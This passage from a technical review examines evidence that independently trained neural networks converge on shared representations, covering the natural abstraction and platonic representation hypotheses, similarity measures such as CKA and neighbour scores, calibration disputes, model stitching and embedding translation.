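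*Shannon observables* (2025) comes closest, because it measures redundancy in terms of information. It studies an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. The paper treats each activation in a layer as a separate source of information about the image and estimates how widely the same information is spread across these sources. After the first round of training, the layers that reconstruct the image were more redundant than layers of the same size that compress it. Widening the narrow layer increased redundancy and reduced the information lost when a single neuron failed.

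The sources here are neurons, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's observables are usually parts of the world. A researcher could adapt the method by using patches of the image as the sources and a candidate latent variable in place of the image. That would measure redundancy, but she would still have to measure mediation separately.

At least one outside project, *Contrapositive Natural Abstraction*, took up the hypothesis itself. It proposed starting from a version too general to be true and narrowing it with counterexamples until it held. One question was whether much larger models always contain the abstractions of smaller ones. The plan was purely mathematical at first, and the author's interests have since shifted.

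There are few experiments partly because few people work on the topic. According to an online survey of alignment research, the whole *Natural Abstractions* agenda has between one and ten full-time researchers, and most of the work listed is theoretical. Computing costs can't fully explain the shortage, because small digit generators can run on an ordinary computer. A student could repeat Wentworth's check on trained and untrained networks and publish the missing figures.

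## Similarity scores across independently trained models

Few researchers have measured natural latents, but many have compared independently trained networks. They give two networks the same items, record the activations, and measure the extent to which items with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. Comparing the networks unit by unit would be meaningless, because unit 7 in one need not correspond to unit 7 in the other, and the networks may differ in size.

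### Neighbours and kernels

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of an item's closest neighbours on which two models agree, averaged over items. Take a photograph of a dog and count two neighbours per item. If the first model puts a wolf and a fox closest to the dog, and the second puts a wolf and a cat there, they share one neighbour out of two and the dog scores 0.5. In general, if *N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) is the set of the *k* items closest to item *i* in model A, the score is the average over all items of

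|*N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*)| / *k*.

Two unrelated models share some neighbours by chance. With *n* items and *k* neighbours per item, the expected score is *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,000 items.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes every pair of items into account. For each model, the researcher makes a table of the inner products between the activations for every two items, which is known as the model's kernel. She centres each table by subtracting its row and column averages (and adding back the overall average). If *K* and *L* are the centred tables, then

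CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²).

A value of 1 means the tables have the same pattern, apart from overall scale, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated.

The neighbour score and CKA can differ widely. Suppose two models each assign a single number to six pictures, two each of dogs, cars and boats. Model A gives the dogs 0 and 1, the cars 10 and 11, and the boats 20 and 21. Model B gives the dogs the same numbers but swaps those of the cars and the boats. Every picture keeps its nearest neighbour, so the neighbour score for *k* = 1 is at its maximum of 1. CKA is only 0.25, because dogs are closer to cars in model A but closer to boats in model B.

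### Earlier work on convergent learning

In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues studied "convergent learning", or whether different networks learn the same representations. That year, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one vision network to the last layers of another through a small trained connection, and found that the early layers were more interchangeable than the late ones. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA for comparing networks and found that larger models were more alike.

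In its strongest version, the idea is that all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. Bansal and colleagues (2021) called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. Dravid and colleagues (2023) found single units that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models, and called them Rosetta neurons.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

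*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) drew this work together and proposed that networks trained for different purposes, and on different kinds of data, are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the models are supposed to be recovering the reality that produces them.

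Their first test compared 78 vision models, of which 17 were transformers and the rest were convolutional networks, an older design. They rated each model by how many of 19 classification tasks it solved, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result in the pool. Then they computed neighbour scores with *k* = 10 on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another than the weak models were. However, 49 of the models were small networks of one design that differed mainly in their training images, some of which were synthetic. A weak model could therefore have differed from the others because it was trained on unusual images.

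The second test compared vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each image, they checked how closely its ten nearest images matched its caption's ten nearest captions. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. For each pair of models, they compared all the layers and kept the highest score.

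Language models that predicted text better had higher similarity scores with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that were more similar to DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or captions, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. Similarity was higher for CLIP, a vision model trained on images with their captions, but fell after CLIP was trained further on image classification.

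The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that the best pair of models shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of 10, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to be explained. Short captions account for part of the low score because they omit most of what a picture shows. Scores rose when Huh and colleagues gave language models longer descriptions of the same images.

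The result also depended on the choice of score. With CKA, they found only a very weak trend, even among models trained on the same kind of data. They preferred the neighbour score because CKA also depends on the distances between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. This is a reasonable argument for ignoring those distances, but doing so gives up part of the original claim, since a complete shared model of reality should fix them too.

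"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three reasons why independently trained models might converge on similar representations. First, the more tasks a model is trained on, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Second, larger models are more likely to reach the best available representation. Third, training favours simple solutions, perhaps more strongly in larger models. Similarity scores alone cannot rule out that the models converge because they share data or designs instead.

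### Why ideal learners would agree

Huh and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument about an idealised world. The world is a sequence of separate events, and each kind of data records every event in its own way without losing anything. A contrastive learner is a network trained to tell observations that occur close together from observations picked at random. If it learns perfectly, the inner product of its activations for two observations *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

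log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*)) ],

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur close together. This quantity is called pointwise mutual information. For example, if lightning and thunder each make up 1% of all observations, and lightning followed by thunder makes up 0.5% of neighbouring pairs, the pair occurs 50 times as often as it would by chance. The logarithm of 50 to base 2 gives 5.6 bits.

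If every event has exactly one image and one description, two images occur together as often as their matching descriptions do. A perfect learner trained on images and another trained on text therefore end up with the same table of inner products, even though no image was paired with a text during training.

Huh and colleagues illustrated their argument with colour. They counted which colours occur near each other in small photographs, and separately looked at how language models represent 20 colour words. Both methods gave roughly the same arrangement of colours, which also resembled a standard map of how people perceive them. But colour suits the argument unusually well, because a colour word refers to a fairly definite range of colours. A caption such as "a man on a bench" fits millions of photographs, and no photograph shows belief in freedom of speech, an example Huh and colleagues took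 from a reviewer.

The ideal argument also implies much higher scores than those measured in the test with captions. Two models with the same table of inner products would have a neighbour score and a CKA of 1. The scores of real models could still be rising towards 1, and most of the later dispute is about whether they are.

### Scores that rise with model size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large models can get high similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. One reason is their width, the number of activations in a layer. If the activations of two models are independent random numbers, CKA averages about *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *d* is the width of each model and *n* is the number of items. With 1,024 items, two unrelated models of width 192 score about 0.16, and two of width 8,192 score about 0.89. The models in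 the caption test covered roughly this range of widths. The effect is smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along a few directions, but it still makes wider models look more alike.

The other reason is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 pairs. If each unrelated pair had a 1% chance of scoring above some level, and the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one such score would be over 99.9%. With only two layers in each model, it would be about 4%. Neighbouring layers are similar, which weakens the effect, but taking the highest score still favours deeper models.

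Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with null calibration, which has four steps:

1. Compute the highest score over all pairs of layers, *s*.
2. Shuffle the items of one model, so that each image goes with a random caption, and compute the highest score again. Repeat this many times.
3. Take a threshold *t* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Report (*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), or zero if *s* is below *t*.

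If the original score is 0.60 and the threshold 0.50, for example, the calibrated score is 0.20. A perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. Calibration lowered CKA's correlation with the ranking of the language models by ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall shape, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. That score's chance level depends on the number of neighbours and items, not on the width of the model, so there was little for calibration to remove.

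Gröger and colleagues concluded that the apparent convergence of the overall layout was mostly an effect of model size, but that models do increasingly have the same items as neighbours. They named this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. The results were similar with video encoders in place of the image models. Larger video encoders shared more neighbours with better language models, while calibrated CKA showed no trend.

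This leaves the main evidence for the platonic hypothesis intact, because it came from the neighbour score, but that evidence can't be extended to the whole layout. Shuffling corrects only for chance agreement. Two untrained vision networks may both represent two dark photographs as similar simply because the photographs have similar pixels, and calibration would not remove that agreement.

### Whether calibration went too far

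In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibration itself can make a trend disappear. The chance level of CKA differs between layers and grows with the number of directions along which a layer's activations vary. When a researcher calibrates the highest score over all layers, the layers with the highest chance level tend to set the threshold, even if the best real match is in another layer.

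This can reverse a trend, as an example with two invented models shows. The smaller model has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, so its calibrated score is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. The larger model has a best score of 0.50, but one of its other layers raises the threshold to 0.30, so its calibrated score is 0.20/0.70, or 0.29, and it looks less aligned after calibration. If the threshold at its best layer was 0.15, calibrating that layer alone would have given 0.41.

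Shi and colleagues found such a reversal in the first generation of LLaMA models, where calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict the drop from each model's activations separately, without comparing the models. But larger language models still had higher calibrated CKA when they compared layers chosen in advance, either halfway through the models or at the end, and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had.

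The calibration of Gröger and colleagues is still a sound test of whether two models agree more than expected by chance. It is less suitable for comparing how much different pairs agree, because each pair's threshold depends on layers that may have nothing to do with the match. But Shi and colleagues' reply does not establish that the whole layout converges, and they claim only that the question is open.

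Tests of similarity between models can be arranged in a lattice, a partial order from stronger to weaker. If two models agree on all distances between items, they must also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every item's neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold. The platonic hypothesis is a claim about the strongest kind of agreement, but its main evidence comes from some of the weaker tests. This can explain the wider dispute, because researchers who use tests of different strengths can reach opposite conclusions about the same two models.

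### Coarse and fine agreement

The neighbour score is also ambiguous. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest to a picture of a red sports car may include a bus and a motorcycle, because the set has nothing closer. A vision model and a language model could agree on these ten but disagree on all finer distinctions. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by adding more images and captions for the models to choose from.

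DINOv2 and a language model from the OpenLLaMA family had a neighbour score of 0.135 with 1,024 items and 0.008 with 15 million. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour for a picture of a car may be another car in the same pose, while the language model's may be another caption about the same make of car. Both are good matches, but they come from different pictures. Chance cannot explain the drop in score, since the expected score for unrelated models was only about 0.01 with 1,024 items. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

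When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. In a collection of a million items, better language models agreed more with DINOv2 about the nearest 1%, but no longer agreed more about the ten nearest neighbours.

Shi and colleagues objected that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of about 1,000 items, but less than a millionth of 15 million, so the two tests cover very different distances. Koepke and colleagues would accept this, since their test was meant to examine smaller distances. The two groups differ mainly on what the result means. Comparisons within one kind of data show that scale alone does not make the score collapse, so the vision and language models seem to organise fine detail differently.

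Koepke and colleagues also ran a test with labelled photographs and captions of up to 500 words, taking the agreement between two vision models as a ceiling. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of that ceiling by CKA, but only 51% to 58% by a measure that compares the full ranking of all distances. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. The high CKA figures are compatible with the CKA trend disappearing after calibration, because the broad layouts of two models' representations can be similar without becoming more similar as the models improve.

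Their results for newer models are less favourable to the platonic hypothesis. They ran the original caption test on 55 language models and looked at those that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest model in the 2024 study, on at least one benchmark. If the old trend had continued, these models should have agreed with DINOv2 more than their predecessors did. When performance was measured by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than guessing their average agreement would have. The trend partly continued when performance was measured in two ways closer to predicting ordinary text. Agreement may have stopped rising, or reasoning tests may have become a poor guide to how well a model represents the contents of a caption, since developers now train models specifically to reason. However, models without this further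 training also departed from the line, which weakens the second explanation.

The natural abstraction hypothesis may require only coarse agreement between models. Wentworth expects different minds to share concepts such as "car", but he does not claim that they will agree on which of two cars is more like a third. A language model that has read only the make of a car cannot sort it by pose. The further claim that models converge on fine detail belongs to the platonic hypothesis.

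### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that comparing neighbour scores with CKA mixes up two differences. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA covers all the items and depends on the distances. If models pass the neighbour test but fail the CKA test, either difference could be responsible.

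To separate the effects of coverage and distance, the researchers used a score that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common; for 1,024 items, each tree has 1,023 links. After calibration, this score also rose with the models' ability. Across the 204 pairs of vision and language models, its rank correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968.

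They then required the models to agree on distances as well. A shared link counts fully if its length is the same in both models, after adjusting for overall scale, and counts less the more the lengths differ. Its weight is exp(−*δ*/*τ*), where *δ* is the difference between the logarithms of the two lengths and *τ* sets how strict the comparison is.

| *τ* | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score left | Spanning-tree score left |
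|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The local and global scores fell at nearly the same rate as the rule became stricter, and the advantage of more capable models shrank. These results are more informative than the drop itself, since a stricter rule must lower the scores. You et al. concluded that models converge on relations between items, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

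The evidence for the global half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues proved that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the models they examined, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The tree score therefore mostly measures the same thing as a neighbour score with *k* = 1, which would also explain the correlation of 0.968. The trees shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that their number grows with model size.

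### Why neighbours can match when distances do not

In May 2026, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy offered an explanation in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. It builds on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. In their model, an object has a small number of attributes, such as "animal" or "has four legs", and these attributes are the same for every network. Each network has its own direction and strength for each attribute. The activations for an object are the sum of its attributes' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus noise.

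If the directions are nearly at right angles and the noise is small, the inner product for two objects depends mainly on the attributes they share. Say a dog shares four attributes with a wolf and one of those four with a car. If one network gives every attribute a strength of 1, the inner products are 4 for the wolf and 1 for the car. If another network gives the attribute shared by all three a strength of 1.5 and leaves the others at 1, the inner products are 5.25 and 2.25. The wolf is closer to the dog than the car is in both networks, but the ratio falls from 4 to about 2.3. Strong models would therefore have the same nearest neighbours but different distances between objects.

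Bangachev and colleagues tested parts of this account by training sparse autoencoders, which express activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In one setting, the dictionary had 16,384 features, with 128 active for each input. The resulting features typically agreed more across models than the original activations did, as the account predicts if the shared attributes are what models have in common. Subtracting each model's average activations and rescaling the result also increased agreement.

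Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more about common words than about rare ones. Their disagreement was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, which is how random error normally shrinks as a sample grows. By that rule, a word that occurs 100 times as often would have a tenth of the disagreement. This supports the idea that some disagreement comes from too little data and that more training could remove it.

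Differences in distance can also arise with unlimited data. Shi and colleagues analysed two contrastive learners with different training objectives in a small mathematical world. As the data grow, both recover the same order of distances, but a squared distance *D* in the first becomes 2(1 − e<sup>−*D*/2*t*</sup>) in the second, where *t* is a setting of the training objective. For *t* = 0.5, squared distances of 0.2 and 2 become about 0.36 and 1.73, so their ratio falls from 10 to less than 5. Every item keeps the same neighbours, but CKA stays below 1 even though both learners have learned the same relation from the same world.

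A low CKA is therefore poor evidence that two models have learned different things about the world. But this result holds for an idealised model, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that several of their predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet its assumptions.

### Likeness and variables

Two networks can also have high similarity scores while tracking different internal variables. In the earlier gear example, one network tracks speed and temperature separately, and another tracks their sum and difference. If the sum and difference are both divided by √2, the second network's representation is a rotation of the first's. The distance between any two gears is then the same in both networks, so both scores are 1.

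The same limit applies to pointwise mutual information, the ideal endpoint of the platonic hypothesis. It depends only on how often observations occur together, so Alice and Bob, from Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, would calculate the same table even if their latent variables were entirely different. The table records how strongly each pair of observations is related, but it doesn't identify a variable that accounts for the relation.

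A unit that responds to dogs and also to wolves seen at dusk could represent "dog" and make mistakes, or it could correctly represent "dog or wolf at dusk". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that scores based on how activations vary together cannot resolve it. Two models that made the same mistakes would agree perfectly under either reading. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects to the proposed endpoint of convergence, arguing that the probabilities of events in the world are not a representation, so representations cannot converge to them. Huh and colleagues could answer that models converge to a representation of those probabilities, as their contrastive learners do, but that answer depends on the idealised world.

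A low similarity score does not rule out a shared concept. Two networks could each represent 100 independent variables with equal strength and have only one of them in common. With enough items, their CKA would be 0.01, although both networks contain the shared variable exactly. A neighbour score of 0.16 therefore cannot refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, just as a score of 0.9 could not confirm Wentworth's mathematical conditions. Similarity scores test the hypothesis rather than those conditions, and they do so indirectly, because they measure how much networks agree about which items are alike, not which concepts produce that agreement.

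A more direct test would start from known variables, as in Wentworth's 2021 plan to train predictors in a simulated world. Li, Ma and colleagues carried out roughly the first half of this plan in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026). They trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope, and gave each network a different pretrained vision model to process its visual input. During training, they compared the networks' neighbours with those of a reference network whose vision model was a small version of DINOv2.

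The networks with other transformer-based vision models mostly became more similar to the reference, while the one with a convolutional vision model stayed different. A network's design might therefore limit which representations it can learn. But the convolutional version was also much worse at some tasks. When used to plan how to push an object to a target, it succeeded in 26% of trials, compared with 68% to 90% for the others. It may simply not have learned that environment well enough to need the same concepts.

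## Translation between the internal representations of different models

By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, a natural latent in one agent's model is a function of any mediator in another's. Researchers can look for such a function by recording two networks' activations on many items and fitting a map that predicts one network's activations from the other's. This is closer to the theorem than a similarity score, which combines everything the networks represent into one number. A map can recover a single shared variable perfectly even if the networks' CKA similarity is close to zero. Translation can also work in only one direction, which a similarity score can't show because it is the same in both. For example, you can calculate the temperature of a gas from its atoms' velocities, but not the velocities from the temperature.

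### Stitching two networks together

In Lenc and Vedaldi's technique, known as model stitching, researchers join the front of one network to the back of another and check whether the combined network still performs its task. In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) credits Lenc and Vedaldi and, later, Bansal and colleagues with showing that a linear layer often suffices to connect the two parts.

Li and colleagues stitched together networks they had trained to predict what would happen next in simulated environments. Each network had six prediction layers. The researchers joined the first three from one network to the last three from another, froze both halves, and trained only two small adapters, one at the join and one at the output. The stitched network then had to plan a route to a goal by repeatedly feeding its own predictions back in, so translation errors could build up. The vision models were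 DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on images with text) and MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of images).

| First three layers | Last three layers | Success in PointMaze | Success in Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

In Wall, the harder environment, the MAE network worked moderately well as the back half but failed almost completely as the front half. It was also the weakest planner of the three there when intact. Li and colleagues suggest that an adapter can convert information into another form but cannot supply information the front half lacks. If so, the MAE network failed because it had not learned the necessary information. But it might instead have learned the information in a form that a small adapter could not read.

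The summary measure divides the stitched network's success rate by the product of the two original rates, which gives a higher figure than dividing by either rate alone. In Wall, the intact DINOv2 and SigLIP networks succeeded in 90% and 86% of trials, so a stitched rate of 62% counts as a retention of 0.80, although it is only 72% of the weaker network's own rate. Training the same adapters behind an untrained front half would be a useful control, because it would show how much of the stitched network's success comes from the adapters themselves.

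### Relative representations

Stitching requires a new trained layer for every pair of networks. Relative representations avoid this by describing each item by its similarity to a fixed set of anchor items. If *E*(*x*) is a network's activation vector for item *x*, and *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ are the anchors, the relative representation is

*r*(*x*) = ( cos(*E*(*x*), *E*(*a*₁)), …, cos(*E*(*x*), *E*(*a*ₖ)) ),

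where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose that one network puts an item at 20° and two anchors at 0° and 90°. The item's relative representation is (0.94, 0.34). If another network turns the whole arrangement by 50°, every activation changes but the relative representation stays the same.

*Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) reports that a component trained on one network's relative representations, which describe each item by its angles to a set of anchor items, can be joined to another network without further training. This worked for images, text, audio and graphs, as long as the items had the same meaning, like an image and its caption. No map is trained between the two networks, so the agreement must already exist in the angles. But the researcher has to know which anchors correspond, and the angles have to match reasonably well.

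Models often disagree about the distances between items that are far apart. In *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared text-embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single vector called an embedding. They grouped pairs of texts by the distance between their embeddings in a Mistral model, then checked how well those distances correlated with the distances in an OpenAI model. The correlation was above 0.8 for the closest pairs and fell to nearly zero for distant pairs.

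Chen and colleagues therefore used many small sets of anchors. They used each set to find possible matches between the two models' embeddings, then used the best-supported matches as new anchors. Starting from 15 known pairs, the method recovered over 90% of the matching texts in one dataset. This is strong evidence of local agreement, but it doesn't establish whether the models share broad concepts. The distance between two embeddings combines all the variables on which the texts differ, so disagreement about some variables can make agreement about the rest hard to detect.

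### Translation without matched examples

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed the anchors altogether. Their method, vec2vec, receives a million embeddings from each of two models, computed from different texts, and never learns which embeddings have similar meanings. One small network converts each model's embeddings into a shared space, and another converts them back out into either model's format. Training combines four demands:

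- A second set of networks tries to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
- An embedding that enters the shared space and returns to its own format should come back unchanged.
- An embedding translated into the other format and back should also come back unchanged.
- Translation should preserve the inner products between embeddings.

Jha and colleagues tested each translated embedding by checking whether the closest of 8,192 embeddings in the target model belonged to the same text. They used five text models built on three different base networks. For models with different base networks, the closest embedding matched in 82% to 100% of cases. The rate was about zero without translation. It was also about zero with optimal transport, a standard method for matching two sets of points, even though they gave it embeddings of the same texts.

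The result means much less for the three models built on BERT, an older language model, because their embeddings matched in 99% to 100% of cases without any translation. The obvious explanation is that they share a base network.

Dar repeated the main experiment with a much simpler method. He grouped each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, matched the clusters by comparing the similarities between them, and used the matched clusters as anchors. He then fitted a rotation and refined it step by step, allowing small departures from an exact rotation. With 60,000 texts instead of two million, he found the right match in 96% to 100% of cases for all 20 combinations of source and target model. Each run took less than ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a GPU. One pair of models often gave a worse result until he used 30 clusters.

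This replication strengthens the evidence considerably, because the original method was unstable. When Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec 15 times on a pair of unrelated models with a fixed amount of training, only three runs reached 80% accuracy. Dar's success with a nearly rigid rotation also suggests that the shared structure is in the embeddings and doesn't depend on a complicated translator.

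However, finding the right text is easier than translating everything the embedding contains. Picking one text out of 8,192 takes only 13 bits, and an embedding has 768 numbers. After Dar's final step, the average cosine between a translated embedding and its target was only 0.49 to 0.71. At a cosine of 0.5, a quarter of the translation's squared length lies in the target's direction. Dar notes that his cosines are low partly because he first subtracted the average embedding, which all texts have in common. Leaving the average in inflates the cosine instead. In a test by Jha and colleagues, translations from the text model GTE to CLIP had a cosine of 0.62, but the right match ranked 3,233rd on average, not far from the 4,096th expected by chance.

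### Where translation fails

Jha and colleagues trained translators on Wikipedia-based questions and answers and also tested them on other kinds of text. For models with different base networks, accuracy was 53% to 100% on tweets, where there were only 800 candidates, but 1% to 60% on medical records. The embeddings contained enough information to tell the records apart, since two of the BERT-based models, E5 and GTE, matched 98% of them without translation. Translating between the two models lowered this to between 54% and 60%.

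Another test comes closer to measuring individual concepts, using a dataset that labels each patient record with diseases from a list of 2,673. Jha and colleagues took the ten disease descriptions closest to each translated embedding and checked whether at least one applied to the patient. At least one did for 9% to 36% of the records when the translation was between different base networks, and for 76% to 100% when the same model embedded both the records and the descriptions. Jha and colleagues note that some preserved concepts, such as "alveolar periostitis", never occur in the translator's training data, and they take this as evidence of a universal representation. The low rates between different base networks suggest that many disease concepts were lost. A translator trained on medical text might preserve more of them, so the losses don't prove that the models lack shared medical concepts.

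Results with CLIP were also mixed. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 72% and depended on the direction of translation. It was 72% from CLIP to Granite, another text model, but only 35% from Granite to CLIP. A single figure for "translatability" would hide both the failures and the difference between directions.

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies the same idea to people. It reports that rotations found without matched examples can translate between embeddings learned from brain scans of different people looking at natural images. This is evidence of a common structure among humans, but it is little evidence about whether humans and artificial networks share concepts, because human brains all have much the same design.

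### Merging and grafting

Wentworth and Lorell cite the success of "grafting and merging" as evidence that different networks converge on common internal representations. Grafting attaches part of one network to another, much as stitching does, and merging combines the weights of several networks, for example by averaging them. Their source is a 2024 blog post by Aristimuño on merging fine-tuned language models. Fine-tuning trains an existing network a little further, and merged models usually start from the same network. If so, they may be compatible because they inherited the same representation rather than converging on it.

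Averaging independently trained networks can fail even if they have learned the same variables. Suppose the first unit of one network computes *x* and the second computes *y*, and another network has them swapped. After averaging, both units compute (*x* + *y*)/2, and the difference between *x* and *y* is lost. Stitching can correct for the swap, so it is the better test of convergence.

### How flexible the map may be

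A sufficiently flexible adapter can translate between almost any two representations. If each network's activations identify the input, some function maps one network's activations to the other's, however different the representations are. This is true even of many untrained networks, which scramble their inputs without losing much information. Successful translation with a large adapter may therefore show only that both networks preserved information about their inputs.

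The natural latent theorem allows any function to translate between two models' representations. Rotations are much stricter because they leave all distances unchanged, so a rotation cannot decode an encrypted representation. If one network stores a gas's temperature and another stores the cube of the temperature, no rotation relates them exactly, although each can be calculated from the other. Failing to find a rotation is therefore poor evidence against the theory, and finding one supports a stronger kind of convergence than the theory requires.

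*DuoJEPA* (2026) describes a further check: fit one rotation between two embedding spaces using the true pairs and another using randomly shuffled pairs, then test both on new items. The shuffled fit shows how well a map could do by chance. This check would not detect an adapter that had learned to decode an arbitrary code, because such an adapter would also work on new items. To detect one, researchers need simple maps and untrained networks as controls.

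### Predicting which variables translate

None of these studies measured mediation or redundancy errors for the variables it translated, so they are hypothesis-level tests. A theory-level test would require predicting, before anyone fits a map, which variables will translate.

A rival theory has come closer to this. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study networks trained to give similar embeddings to the two members of each training pair. They prove that if one ideal network of this kind is trained on images and another on text, both learn the same embedding up to a rotation, provided that the image pairs and the text pairs relate the same scenes in the same way. For example, an image pair could be two photographs of a scene, and a text pair could be two captions for it.

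The theory also predicts what will fail to translate. Two crops of one photograph share its lighting as well as its subject. If cropping preserves the lighting better than it preserves some property of the scene, a network trained on such crops may use one of its limited dimensions for the lighting. No rotation can match that dimension to anything in a network trained on captions, because the captions do not determine the lighting.

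In their experiments, a text network trained on pairs of captions for the same scene needed 42 times fewer training samples than one trained on ordinary next-token prediction to reach the same neighbour score with DINOv2. Their formula for how the score grows also predicted the results of 85 new training runs about as accurately as repeating each run with a different random seed would have. These predictions were made in advance, but they concern the overall score, not what happens to particular variables such as lighting.

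Natural latent theory could make predictions about particular variables, in bits. Suppose a researcher splits passages of text in half, trains one recurrent network to read forwards and another to read backwards, and records the activations that each carries across the midpoint. The forward network's activations depend only on the first half and the backward network's only on the second, like the two extreme mediators in Wentworth and Lorell's converse proof. If a passage's topic has a redundancy error of 0.02 bits and each set of activations has a mediation error of 0.05 bits, the theorem implies that either set determines the topic to within 0.05 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.09 bits. The theorem does not guarantee this for a weekday mentioned only in the first half.

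The informative test cases are variables that each half partly reveals, such as the author's profession or the year of the events. The weekday is too easy because the backward network has not yet read it. A researcher would rank the partly revealed variables by redundancy error, then train decoders to recover them from the activations of many networks with different designs. If decoders left far more than 0.09 bits of uncertainty about the topic, the theorem would still be true, but either the networks would violate one of its assumptions or the decoders would be too weak. The theory would gain support if redundancy error were a better predictor of which variables translate than a simpler measure, such as how often each variable comes up in the training text.

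## Why models agree: the world, shared data or shared architecture

Two networks may represent photographs similarly because the world has a structure that any good predictor comes to represent. They may also do so because they learned from the same human-made data, such as Wikipedia and the photographs people put online, or because they share a design and a training method that lead to similar activations whatever the data. Only the first explanation supports the natural abstraction hypothesis in its strong form, which covers minds of many designs with many kinds of experience. If shared data is the reason, today's language models may still have human concepts, but a model trained on something else might not.

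The explanations predict different results when researchers remove one possible cause:

| Networks compared | If the world is the reason | If shared data is the reason | If shared design is the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, same design | Little agreement | Little agreement | Agreement |
| Same design, separate sources of data about the same things | Agreement | Less agreement | Agreement |
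| Different designs, same data | Agreement | Agreement | Less agreement |

All three could be partly right, so what matters is how much agreement remains after each change.

### Untrained networks

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, May 2026) compared 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Usama and Chang gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and recorded the activations at the last token of each problem. They did the same with untrained models, which had random weights. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained models also shared 59% of each problem's five nearest neighbours, compared with 44% for trained models. Usama and Chang concluded that much of the apparent convergence comes from the transformer design, and that training makes models less alike.

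The CKA figure alone would not be convincing, because wide layers inflate it. With 800 items, unrelated random activations of width 3,000 would score about 0.79. The neighbour score is more convincing, because it would be below 1% by chance.

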